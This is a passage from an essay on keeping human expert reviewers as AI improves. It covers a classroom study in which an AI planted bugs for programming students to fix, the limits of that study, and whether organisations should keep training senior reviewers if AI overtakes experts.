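Teachers can also plant errors for students to fix. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues tried this with 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland (*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, 2026). Students described a program in ordinary language, and an AI wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the system asked the AI for five faulty versions and showed the student the first one that ran but failed a test. One faulty version counted every negative number twice. Students could rarely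 finish a task by prompting alone, so they usually had to read the code and repair it.

When the first bug a student met was planted, the student edited the code directly 68% of the time, compared with 45% when it was one of the AI's own mistakes. Students fixed 90% of these planted bugs at the next attempt, compared with 51% of the AI's own mistakes. The planted bugs were easier by design, because the system added them to code that already worked. Many students said the exercise helped them practise understanding and debugging code.

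But Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure the students' skill before and after, so we don't know whether the students became better at finding errors. The tests also told students when the code was wrong, whereas a working reviewer usually has to notice that without a warning. A course that trains reviewers should therefore mix faulty programs with correct ones, as a planted-error test of working reviewers does, and not tell students which are which.

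### If AI overtakes the experts first

All this training might turn out to be unnecessary. In the staffing example, halving the intake does no harm for five years, and Margondai and colleagues found several fields in which AI went from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it within one or two years. A hospital could spend five years training a reviewer whom the AI already outperforms by the time they qualify. If an AI becomes better than every senior reviewer on every type of case, people who correct its answers will usually do more harm than good, and a shortage of senior reviewers won't matter.

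An organisation that relies on AI overtaking its senior reviewers has to be right about when that will happen, and for which cases. An AI that beats specialists on average may still be worse on a few important kinds of case, like the fuel-reserve rule that Claude got wrong every time. Training people whom the AI then overtakes wastes some salaries and teaching time. But if the organisation stops training and the AI doesn't overtake them, it can't produce a new senior for at least five years, and by then it may have few people left who can teach. It makes more sense to reduce training one task at a time, once tests show that seniors no longer improve the AI's results on that task.

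Experts would still have work to do after that. Someone has to decide what the AI should aim for, such as how many false alarms are worth one more cancer found. A doctor can examine a patient and learn things the AI isn't told. Experts can also compare the AI's answers with what later happens to patients, investigate when results get worse, and rule out some wrong answers even when they don't know the right one. If the AI fails or an organisation no longer trusts it, someone has to be able to do the work without it.

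These jobs would probably need fewer people than checking every answer does, but those people would still need deep knowledge of the task, and they could no longer get it from routine work. Chess still has strong human players decades after engines overtook them, but people play chess because they enjoy it. Few radiologists would read thousands of normal mammograms unpaid, so a hospital would have to pay them to practise on cases that the AI could handle better.
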